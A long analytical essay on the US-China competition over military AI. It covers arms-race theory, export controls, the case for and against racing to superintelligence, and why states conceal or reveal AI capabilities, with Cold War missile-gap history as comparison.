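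The fear of a large first-mover advantage comes mostly from systems that do not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match competent people at most mental tasks, and superintelligence would far exceed human ability in nearly all of them. Some researchers expect that if AI took over the work of improving AI, there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation builds the next one faster. The leading state might then get so far ahead that no other could catch up. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes this line as the essence of the case for racing.

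Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence might find an enemy's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Either would destroy the enemy's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures could defeat even approaches designed by a superintelligence. Other scholars expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it is of much use.

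Fearon may well be right about the technology, but governments can act on mistaken fears, as Europe's did in 1914. If governments believe AI can give one side a decisive lead, it probably belongs in the most dangerous case in Jervis's table, where offensive and defensive weapons look alike and offence has the advantage. If they don't, it probably belongs in the less dangerous case where the weapons look alike but defence has the advantage.

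States may also react to a rival by giving machines more control over military decisions, a change that no budget records. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who promoted AI in the American military, once asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators, and their decisions are bad, but they're faster". Scharre calls the danger an arms race in speed. Even if neither army wants to take people out of decisions, each may do so because it fears the other will react first. He compares this with high-frequency trading, where rival algorithms have crashed markets within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading in a crash, but he knows of no equivalent for a war.

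### The United States and China since 2014

Accounts of the moves and countermoves usually start with the Third Offset. Chuck Hagel, then the American defence secretary, announced it in November 2014 as a search for technologies that would keep the American military ahead. The first offset had used nuclear weapons to make up for larger Soviet forces, and the second had used precision-guided weapons and stealth aircraft. Hagel's deputy, Robert Work, put AI and autonomous systems at the centre of the third.

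Hagel cited China's and Russia's military modernisation as a reason, so this was openly a response to rivals. But the Pentagon was responding mainly to long-range missiles that could keep American ships and aircraft away from China's coast, not to Chinese AI. Congress had also capped defence spending, which made advanced technology more attractive than a larger force.

In July 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That October, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress that the armed forces should speed up "intelligentized" development. In this doctrine, AI takes over much of the targeting, operational planning and control of weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligentized warfare as on the horizon.

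Chinese military writers had studied the Third Offset closely, and the 2017 plan presented AI as a new focus of international competition. This makes it likely that China was partly reacting to the American programme, but it doesn't show that China would have acted differently without it. The army had already moved through official phases of "mechanized" and "informatized" modernisation, and AI was an obvious next step. Much of the plan concerned industry. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer, for *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years.

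American officials treated the plan as a challenge. The Department of Defense launched its first AI strategy in February 2019. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned of China's progress and called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI. According to Transformer, the department's funding requests for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

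Some of the people who gave these warnings stood to gain from them. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI prepared data for AI systems, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. Transformer does not show that the lobbying caused the rise in spending, and contractors may believe their own warnings. But the money gave companies a reason to repeat the warnings regardless of what China did.

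The clearest case of a move against the rival came in October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, spoke of doing everything possible "to deny China the most advanced technology", according to the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, a German political foundation. Several officials who shaped the policy had worked on the long-term risks of AI, and Transformer reports that they were concerned partly with who would reach AGI first. American companies' profits explain little of the policy, because the controls reduced their sales. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had once held about 95 per cent of the Chinese market.

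Richardson's equations do not account for export controls. The United States restricted China's access to chips it needed, rather than adding to its own arms, and China responded by trying to make them at home. An expert interviewed by the World Economic Forum (2025) expected China to treat any renewed sales as temporary and keep investing in its own factories and design tools. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which tighter American controls push China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly around Taiwan. The controls cannot fully explain China's investment, since it had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, but Chinese leaders did learn from them how much depending on foreign suppliers could hurt China.

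The United States then partly reversed its export controls. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200, a more capable chip than earlier rules had permitted, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. A month later it began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Perry World House's *A Strategy of Extraction* describes this as deal-making that conflicts with the administration's stated aim of technological leadership.

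That same January the Pentagon adopted its most openly competitive document on AI, a strategy that defence secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth writes of an "AI arms race" in which "speed wins". He orders seven "pace-setting projects", including drone swarms and AI agents for planning battles, and wants new commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that is not in law. Hegseth tells his staff to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The memorandum does not define alignment, which in AI research means making a system pursue the goals its makers intend.

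The strategy describes a race but contains little evidence that the United States was reacting to anything China did. Hegseth mentions "adversaries" but names no country or foreign programme. He writes that American commercial innovation is fuelling the race and that the United States already leads. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, gave a domestic reason for the change, saying that the department had used too little AI in the past and wanted to be more efficient. The memorandum also forbids models with "ideological 'tuning'" and attacks diversity programmes, which has more to do with American politics than with China.

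Throughout this sequence, each government watched the other and sometimes responded, but seldom by building the same thing. American planners turned to AI in response to missiles, while China responded to chip controls by building chip factories. Domestic motives were strong enough that both would probably have built a good deal of military AI anyway. In Richardson's model, this means that *g* and *h*, the motives independent of the rival's arms, are large. Nobody has measured *k* and *l*, which represent how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms.

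### Is this an arms race?

To count as an arms race, the two build-ups have to be rapid, and each has to be partly a response to the other.

Scharre told Rodriguez in October 2025 that the United States and China were competing over the adoption of AI, not over spending on it, which made up only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget. With tanks and aircraft, working out how to use the technology mattered more than having it first or having the best version, and he expects the same of AI. If he is right, a rival's budget is a poor guide to its strength, because an army that spends less but reorganises faster could be stronger.

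Scharre's figure of 1 per cent is out of date. AI and joint command (the networks that link sensors and commanders across the services) make up about 4 per cent of the $1,450 billion fiscal 2027 request. The two shares aren't strictly comparable, since joint command includes a lot of ordinary communications equipment, but the Pentagon was still asking for a large increase. Most of that increase depended on one-time money that Congress seemed unlikely to approve. Without it, AI's share would probably fall back towards 1 per cent.

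The share of a defence budget spent on AI is a weak test of whether an arms race is under way, because software costs little compared with ships and even a small programme can frighten a neighbour. China's spending on military AI is also so uncertain that nobody can show that spending on one side follows spending on the other. The United States clearly wants rapid growth, and the two governments clearly watch each other. The term "arms race" therefore describes their intentions better than it describes the spending measured so far.

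### Who built the race narrative

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, goes further than Scharre. He argues that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In a passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the real race to AGI is among companies based mostly in the United States.

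Much in Chinese policy documents supports him. He and Kristy Loke report in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that the government wants AI mainly to move the economy away from low-cost exports. The AI+ Initiative, China's broadest plan for the technology, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to a Transformer article that draws on research Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. The five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also has not gathered the country's compute into one project, which a serious state effort to build AGI would presumably require.

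Transformer also documents how American companies used the story. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. When OpenAI advised the Trump administration on AI policy, it mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its arguments for looser copyright rules.

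The narrative came from politicians, officials and policy experts as well as companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects similar language from both American parties, including the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democratic senator Maria Cantwell. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, by He and Heeks, traces the narrative largely to officials and policy experts who see dual-use technology as central to national security. Some of these officials and experts would worry about China even if nobody lobbied them.

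The evidence from China is mixed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* points to a Bank of China investment programme of one trillion yuan and to official advice that leading AI researchers and executives avoid travelling to the United States. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, three of China's main AI developers, have said that they want to build AGI. China may also be holding back because it lacks chips. David Feith, in an analysis for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced computing capacity as the United States in 2026. A government that cannot win a race on computing capacity has a reason to emphasise adoption instead, even if it would race with more chips. Any secret programme would also be missing from public plans.

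More importantly for the security dilemma, a country can build military AI without racing to AGI. Xi called for an intelligentized army, and at an exercise in 2025 China displayed four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, as Peter Quaranto notes in an essay for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence counts strongly against the claim that Beijing has staked everything on superintelligence, but it is much weaker evidence that China's armed forces are not competing.

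Rendall and colleagues take up his argument in their October 2026 paper and ask what would happen if the story came true. They see three dangers for the United States in a race. China might win it. Fear of a sudden shift in power might start a war, especially over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Or both governments might lose control of the AI because developers in a hurry would skimp on safety. They think a preventive war is fairly unlikely, since leaders tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power. They worry more about such a war if one side could see the other's AI rapidly improving itself.

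In their view, China does not yet seem to be racing, and America has done so inconsistently. They note that neither country has imposed nuclear-style secrecy and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls. The H200 sales are weaker evidence against a race than they appear, since a government trying to win one might still allow the sales in order to collect 25 per cent of Nvidia's proceeds. Hegseth's memorandum and the fiscal 2027 budget request are hard to reconcile with the idea that the American race is mostly rhetoric. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) already sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the superpowers.

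Their stronger warning is that if American leaders keep announcing a race, China may decide it has to join one. Such announcements have already affected Chinese debate. Transformer reports that when the White House opened its 2025 AI Action Plan by declaring a race for global dominance, a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai complained that this made it harder for people in China to argue for safety rules.

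### The case for racing

The Pentagon argues that restraint by one side would hand the other an advantage. On 23 September 2026 its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, rejected calls for a slowdown and said that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", MeriTalk reported. Eleven days earlier Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. Stanley accepted that the technology carried risks but wanted to use American companies' lead for military purposes.

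The argument holds even if China is not aggressive. As in the trust dilemma, a substantial chance that China will arm anyway can be enough to make American restraint too risky. Because software is hard to count, American officials could not easily find out if China broke a promise to hold back.

But a slowdown need not be unilateral. On the day Stanley spoke, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development. He also urged Trump and Xi to negotiate a joint pause. Stanley's objection applies to the bill, which would bind only American developers until China agreed to something similar, but not to the joint pause. "Disarmament" is also a strong word for slowing down, since a country with fifty times its rival's supply of new AI chips could delay a release by a few months and still be heavily armed.

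Aschenbrenner treats safety as a reason to race. He wrote in June 2024 that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could spend part of it on making its systems safe. A developer with a twelve-month lead can stop for six months to fix a dangerous model and remain ahead, but one with a two-month lead would fall four months behind and might not dare to stop. From a strong position, the United States could then oversee an international safety regime. Aschenbrenner also feared that a dictatorship with superintelligence might never fall, a fear that Rendall and colleagues consider reasonable.

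The argument works only if the lead is long enough to use. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese laboratories would follow closely behind an American superintelligence, much as the Soviet Union followed with the atomic bomb. *The Great AI Game*, published by oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, finds that freely available models have regularly caught up with the most advanced ones within months. Aschenbrenner could answer that months are enough if AI is improving itself very quickly. A lead could then be decisive as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines the term, meaning sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*).

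That answer makes the race more dangerous, as Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). If superintelligence gives its owner total dominance, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to sabotage the project or go to war over it. Rendall and colleagues think Aschenbrenner assumed that China would let the United States finish and then accept its terms. They add that an American monopoly could help someone become a dictator there.

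The leading state would also have to choose to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner imagined a government that raced in order to slow down later, but Hegseth ordered his department to treat slowness as the greater risk. Hegseth's memorandum concerns military use of existing models, so it doesn't settle what a government would do with a superintelligence. Still, officials who have spent years removing delays may find it hard to introduce one when they are close to winning.

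The case for racing is strongest if China would go as fast as it can whatever the United States does. American restraint would then do nothing to slow China, and a longer American lead would at least allow more time for caution. If China instead speeds up in response to the United States, racing loses part of the lead it is meant to create. The current American lead in compute is also due in good part to export controls on chips, which the United States could keep without developing its own military AI any faster.

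## Why states hide what their military AI can do

Each government reacts to what it believes the other has, and each tries to keep the other uncertain. This secrecy is partly habit, since officials seldom get into trouble for classifying too much. But governments also have sound military reasons to hide what their AI can do, and several of these are stronger for software than they were for ships and missiles.

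### What disclosure would cost

A rival who learns of a weapon can prepare for it. How much this matters depends on the weapon. A new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, but a way into an air-defence network may stop working as soon as the enemy finds the flaw. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, use the term "clandestine capabilities" for weapons that depend on a weakness in the enemy's systems and can lose all their value once the enemy knows about them.

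Weaknesses in a state's own systems are just as sensitive. An image classifier, for example, is software that sorts what a drone's camera sees into categories such as tank, truck and ambulance. Every classifier makes mistakes, often ones that no person would make. An enemy who learned that a classifier overlooked tanks under a certain pattern of netting would cover its tanks with that netting. With a copy of the software, the enemy could test thousands of disguises on a computer before risking a vehicle. Publishing an overall accuracy of 98 per cent would reveal little, but listing the errors would show an enemy how to defeat the system.

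AI is also unusually easy to copy. Training produces a file of numbers called the model's weights. A government that steals the plans of a fighter aircraft still has to build the aircraft, whereas one that steals weights needs only enough chips to run them. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), the former NATO official Ernest Herold said that China had drawn on months of access to the American company Lockheed Martin's files for its J-20 fighter. Austin Long replied that it was unclear how much sensitive technology the thieves had obtained beyond the aircraft's basic shape. That doubt would not apply to stolen weights, because they are the finished model. Training methods can be even easier to steal, since a person may be able to explain a good idea in one conversation.

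Finally, a state can use secrecy to hide that it is behind, for example by classifying a drone programme that has failed. This works because strong states also keep quiet, to preserve the advantage of surprise, so a rival cannot tell from silence alone whether a state is strong or weak.

### Why a rival's word counts for little

Two governments with such secrets could in principle share what they know before fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon explained why they usually don't. He imagined two states dividing $100, where a war would cost each of them $20 and give the winner everything. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 from fighting, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is sure it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 can give both that much.

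More generally, let *p* be the first state's estimate of its own chance of winning and *r* the second state's estimate of its own. A split that both accept exists only if

(100p − 20) + (100r − 20) ≤ 100, or p + r ≤ 1.4.

When the two governments agree about the odds, *p* and *r* add up to 1. Because war is costly, they can still reach a settlement if they disagree somewhat, but not if each puts its chance of winning at 75 per cent.

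Governments might disagree about the likely outcome of a war because they believe their own propaganda, because their analysts judge a new technology differently, or because one side has private information about its strength or intentions. Fearon counts only private information as a fully rational cause. He argues that rational people with the same facts should reach the same estimate. That standard is probably too strict for AI. Few armies have fought with these systems, so two competent staffs could read the same test results and still disagree about who would win.

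But private information is only half of his explanation. Each government knows that the other has secrets and that its own estimate may therefore be wrong. Both could gain by sharing what they know, but their incentives to misrepresent it hold them back. A state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions or hide it to keep the advantage of surprise. It may also hide its readiness to fight to avoid looking like the aggressor.

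Rivals have little reason to believe a state's mere statements about its military AI. If a rival demanded less from any state that claimed to have a working drone swarm, every state would make the claim, with or without a swarm, and the rival would learn nothing from it. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but Germany's foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

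A signal is credible when a weaker or less determined state would be unwilling to send it. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. These steps also set off security dilemmas, so a government may be unable to show its strength convincingly without alarming its neighbours.

In his account of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Japan's position was close to that of a state with a good secret weapon. Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff gave his own side a fifty-fifty chance, provided it attacked at once. The two estimates add up to nearly 1.5, which would rule out any bargain in the $100 example, though nobody can say what the real limit was. Japan's leaders had better intelligence about both armies and would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians would not have believed them if they had announced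 how good their forces were, and explaining how they planned to win would have made winning less likely.

Even without secrecy, states may fail to reach a bargain because they cannot trust each other to keep it. This is Fearon's other cause of war. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both causes to superintelligence and puts more weight on the lack of trust. If a state is about to become far stronger, its rival may know exactly how strong it is and still doubt any promise it makes.

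### When governments show a weapon

The drawback of secrecy is that a weapon nobody knows about cannot deter anyone. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks, but does not tell the world in time. Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary behind much of the Third Offset, described the Pentagon's approach in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

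Much earlier scholarship assumed that states would almost always conceal clandestine capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states sometimes gain by revealing them in long peacetime competitions. A government guards a capability most closely when it has no other way to do the same job and a rival could easily develop a countermeasure.

Their main case is the American hunt for Soviet missile submarines. In the 1960s the United States could track these submarines, and it counted on this for warning of a major war. It kept the ability secret because it expected the Soviet Union to make its submarines harder to track if it found out. A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, revealed the secret. The Soviet navy responded with longer-range missiles and kept its submarines close to home, where its other forces could protect them. The United States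 needed years to recover part of the ability it had lost.

By the 1980s it had recovered enough for admirals to discuss the subject in public testimony to Congress. They were now confident that the Soviet Union could not easily build quiet submarines, however much it learned. One former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets a mountain too high to climb. Long thinks this was fairly effective, although it is hard to separate the effect of the testimony from everything else discouraging Soviet planners by then.

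Whether a government gains by revealing a capability also depends on timing. In an all-out war, it will use what it has. In a crisis, it may reveal a capability to make a rival back down, but the rival can then fix the weakness that the capability exploits and return to the dispute two years later. Long therefore thinks revealing is most useful in peacetime, when a government can turn the impression it makes into lasting political gains.

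Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a government can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. It can demonstrate that it can hit ships at a certain range, for example, and keep the missile's technical data secret. The United States apparently did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union see that the aircraft were a real threat while feeding it false details of how they worked. As late as 1988, the CIA had found no evidence of a Soviet system for defeating the aircraft.

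A state can also make a rival waste money by revealing only part of a weapon. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, describes showing just enough that competitors spend on defences against something they only partly understand. This may be clever against a greedy rival, but in a frightened one it encourages the same overestimate that, in Richardson's model, turned an arms race that would have levelled off into one without limit.

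### A drone swarm and a hacking model

The choice between deterrence now and surprise later can be written as a rough inequality. Let *D* be the deterrent benefit of revealing something, *w* the chance of war and *S* the thing's military value in that war. Let *u* be the share of that value that no other weapon could replace, and *f* the chance that the rival finds a countermeasure in time. Revealing makes sense when

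D > w × S × u × f.

The right-hand side is the expected loss. In the table, *w* is 10 per cent and *S* is 100. The other numbers are guesses, meant only to show how the conditions work.

| What the state reveals | u | f | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| That its drone swarm works | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| How the drones recognise targets | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| That its AI model can find flaws in software | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
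| A particular flaw the model has found | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.2 |

If each disclosure brought a deterrent benefit of 2, the state would reveal that the swarm works and that the model can find flaws, and hide the rest.

Missiles and aircraft can do part of a drone swarm's job, since they can attack many of the same targets. A swarm is also slow to counter. In *AI is for Allies*, Hochberg and Gomez (2024) expect drones that navigate and choose targets by themselves to withstand jamming of satellite navigation and radio links, so that stopping them will take new physical interceptors or directed-energy weapons such as lasers. These defences take years to build in quantity. But if the enemy learns which features the drones look for, decoys and paint may be enough to defeat them. A state therefore has good reason to fly the swarm at a parade but keep its software secret.

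It is less clear whether a state gains by hiding an offensive cyber model. A single software flaw is a classic example of something to hide, because a rival that learns of it may need to correct only a few lines of code. A flaw that opens the only route into a network with no internet connection is even more valuable, because it is harder to replace. But the model that found the flaw can still be used to look for others after that one is fixed. A government could demonstrate the model's skill on obsolete software without disclosing anything it planned to use.

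The weak point in this reasoning is the value assumed for *f*. A rival with a comparable model could search its own networks and fix the same vulnerabilities first, and an impressive demonstration might prompt it to start. If *f* rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the expected loss rises from 1.8 to 3, and hiding the model becomes the better choice. Governments may therefore say less about their cyber models as their rivals' models improve.

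### What Washington and Beijing publish

The United States mostly follows this pattern. The Department of War says publicly what its data centres and chips are for, but it classifies the details of the $2.4 billion it wants for "AI-enabled deterrence" and some information about the drone programme. The January 2026 strategy also has a classified annex.

Keeping a deterrent secret is odd. The Pentagon may intend to reveal these capabilities later or let China glimpse them privately, or it may hope that knowing only their name and price will worry China enough. It may also have used the word "deterrence" in its budget request just to help win funding.

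American officials hide the most sensitive weapons from most of their own colleagues. Special access programmes limit each secret to a short list of people, so someone cleared to know about the B-21 bomber may know nothing about cyber weapons. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, such weapons can appear as what one participant called "magic pixie dust", which players have to trust exists and will work. Holmes adds that troops who never practise with a secret weapon will probably use it badly. The access limits also exclude most people who might question the risks.

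China publishes so little about its budgets that outsiders mostly guess what it spends on military AI, but it is more willing to display hardware, such as its armed robot "wolves". Holmes saw the same approach in the Chinese navy, which built destroyers resembling American ones and let specialists advertise the likeness, but withheld the technical facts that would show whether the ships were as good. He considers this sound practice. Some of China's secrecy may conceal weakness, but outsiders cannot tell how much.

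### How secrets get out

Governments do not fully control what their rivals learn. Long told International Security that he and Green never found a satisfactory way for their theory to account for a state's ability to keep secrets. Herold thinks the internet has made theft worse, while Long is not sure. The forum post *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that spying tends to shrink the leader's lead in a technology race and increase hostility between the competitors. However, states cannot always trust the information they steal, because its owner may have planted falsehoods in it.

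Commercial suppliers are a newer problem for states that want secrecy. Herold, who has also worked for IBM, said that technology companies tend to favour shared standards and openness, though he found that they quickly learn what defence customers require. AI products are also often public. Hegseth wants the military to use new commercial models within 30 days of their release, so Chinese engineers could study the civilian version of a model at about the time American officers start using it. They would not see any changes made with classified data, but the military version would probably share some of the civilian version's weaknesses.

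Companies and universities also publish many of the methods behind these models. Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, and a government can do little to stop this without restricting where they work.

Armies that fight together also have to share secrets. In Afghanistan, General Stanley McChrystal replaced "need to know" with "need to share". Under the old rule, officers who knew about a roadside bomb might have let an allied patrol drive towards it to protect their source.

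### Will AI shorten the life of secrets?

Some secrets may come out without a spy, a leak or a careless supplier. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based on interviews with senior national security figures, asks whether AI will shorten the time states can keep secrets. It distinguishes social secrets, such as what ministers said about a war plan, from technological secrets about how the physical world works.

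Social secrets, such as what was said in a closed meeting, depend on good security and on people being hard to predict. AI might work out what was probably said from information that nobody thought to protect. Anne Neuberger, a former White House cyber official, has said that military operations follow patterns that could help enemies find American forces.

Others can discover a secret technology independently. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key, and kept it secret for years before outside researchers reinvented it and published it. An AI that was good enough at physics or mathematics might work out a secret weapon's design in the same way. If it also found faster ways to break codes, a government's rivals could use it to read messages they have intercepted and stored to decrypt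 later. That would be a problem for governments that expect to keep some documents secret for 50 or 75 years.

AI could make old secrets easier to uncover while also creating new ones that are harder to discover. Weapons research has needed many scientists and a great deal of money, which gave rivals something to watch. Pruet and colleagues point out that a breakthrough made by AI inside a small data centre might be practically invisible from outside.

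The paper presents all this as an open question and does not measure how fast secrets are becoming harder to keep. OpenAI also has an interest in governments believing that its technology will change the balance of power. The argument about technological secrets is more convincing, because people were independently rediscovering such secrets long before AI. Guessing what ministers said is less reliable, and a confident wrong guess could be worse than no guess.

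### What can and cannot be hidden

Some facts about military AI are much easier to protect than others.

| Fact | How easy to hide | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How well a system performs | Easy | Test results are files, and a display need not show the limits |
| When a machine may fire without human approval | Easy | The rule may be a software setting that an officer can change in minutes |
| Which weaknesses a cyber model has found | Easy, until someone uses them | They leave no trace outside the owner's computers |
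| Large purchases of advanced chips | Hard | Few companies make the chips, and both sellers and customs offices keep records |
| Large data centres | Hard | They need land, cooling and a great deal of electricity |
| What a data centre is doing | Fairly easy | Military and civilian work can run on the same chips |

A government would struggle to hide a site built to train the largest models, though smuggling can obscure chip purchases and small data centres are easier to miss.

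The facts that matter most in a crisis are mostly easy to hide. Counting the chips in a building, for example, does not show whether a swarm will attack without an order. To reassure a rival about that, a government would have to let it inspect the software. *Dual Use Deception* warns that because the technology is so closely tied into other systems, proving good behaviour could expose those systems too. Even a truthful demonstration might not reassure the rival for long, since the government could change the setting the next day.

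## How secrecy hinders discussion of the risks

A government that hides its military AI from a rival also hides it from most of the people who might notice problems. Secrecy has sound military reasons, but it leaves rivals guessing, keeps scientists from learning of failures, makes legislators and voters rely on leaks in their debates, and cuts officials off from their own colleagues. The best evidence of these effects comes from the Cold War, because governments have since released records from that period.

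### Rivals plan for the worst

Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, explained in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967) how he decided what forces the country needed: "Security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case." A planner who thinks a rival has between 10 and 200 missiles therefore prepares for 200, and the rival's secrecy keeps the upper figure high.

The "missile gap" of 1957–61 began this way. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. That December, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). The agencies lowered their forecasts over the next two years, but they were still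 far too high. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection of essays and declassified papers, includes the forecasts of February 1960 alongside the numbers that analysts later established.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

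The joint forecast of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Foreigners could not enter most of the Soviet Union, and for most of the 1950s Western agencies had no spy with access to the missile programme. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed in February 1959 that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact. But the Soviet Union had decided, probably in 1958, to deploy only a few of its cumbersome first model and wait for better ones. It kept testing that model, so the tests gave outsiders little hint of the decision.

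Some analysts were puzzled because Roland Inlow of the CIA had calculated that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and a great many factories, and nobody had seen them. But American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so, according to the CIA, estimators refused to conclude from a lack of evidence that there were no missiles. This was reasonable, but it meant that years of finding no missiles did little to lower the estimates.

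With so few facts, each armed service could argue for the number that suited it. An August 1960 estimate with 36 dissenting footnotes gave forecasts for mid-1963 that ranged from 200 Soviet launchers (the Army and Navy) to 700 (the Air Force). The Air Force, which ran the American bombers and ICBMs, had the most to gain from a high forecast. McNamara always maintained that the Air Force had misread the data in good faith.

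The first successful reconnaissance satellite, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights. By the following summer, satellite photographs had identified two ICBM complexes and shown that many other suspected sites were not ICBM sites. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had also told the CIA and the British that Khrushchev was bluffing. In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 operational launchers, which was still above the true number of four. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof that the Soviet force was small to a satellite mission late that year, which ruled out a hidden force in unexplored parts of Siberia.

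Without waiting for proof, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once after Sputnik, and it deployed its first ICBMs in 1959. By 1961 it was clearly ahead. McNamara recalled that it had about 6,000 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 300, though few on either side were on missiles. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 underground Minuteman launchers and 656 launchers on Polaris submarines.

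The missile gap cannot explain all of that build-up. Time's *The Atomic Arsenal* counted 144 Polaris missiles at sea when McNamara was already in office, with 512 more to come by 1968, so most of the Polaris missiles arrived after satellites had disproved the gap. The Soviet Union also began to deploy better missiles in larger numbers. Still, for about four years Soviet secrecy had helped Americans who wanted more weapons, because nobody could show that they were wrong. Khrushchev had made four launchers look like a large force, and the Soviet Union then faced an opponent that had built up its own weapons in response.

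Satellites are unlikely to reassure planners who worry about a rival's AI, because they can photograph a data centre but cannot show how good a model is at breaking into networks. A government may even misjudge its own position. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

### Scientists cannot study failures they never hear of

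In October 1960 a new type of Soviet ICBM exploded at its launch site, killing or injuring hundreds of people. Moscow Radio announced that Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the missile forces, had died in an air crash. The Soviet press never mentioned the explosion. American analysts worked out what had happened only gradually, partly from an unusual number of flights to the area and a three-month halt in testing. The engineers on the programme presumably investigated, but nobody outside it could ask what had gone wrong or whether the work had been rushed.

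Secrecy about failures may matter more for AI because military versions of commercial models probably share some of the originals' faults, and many of the people best able to explain those faults work for companies or universities.

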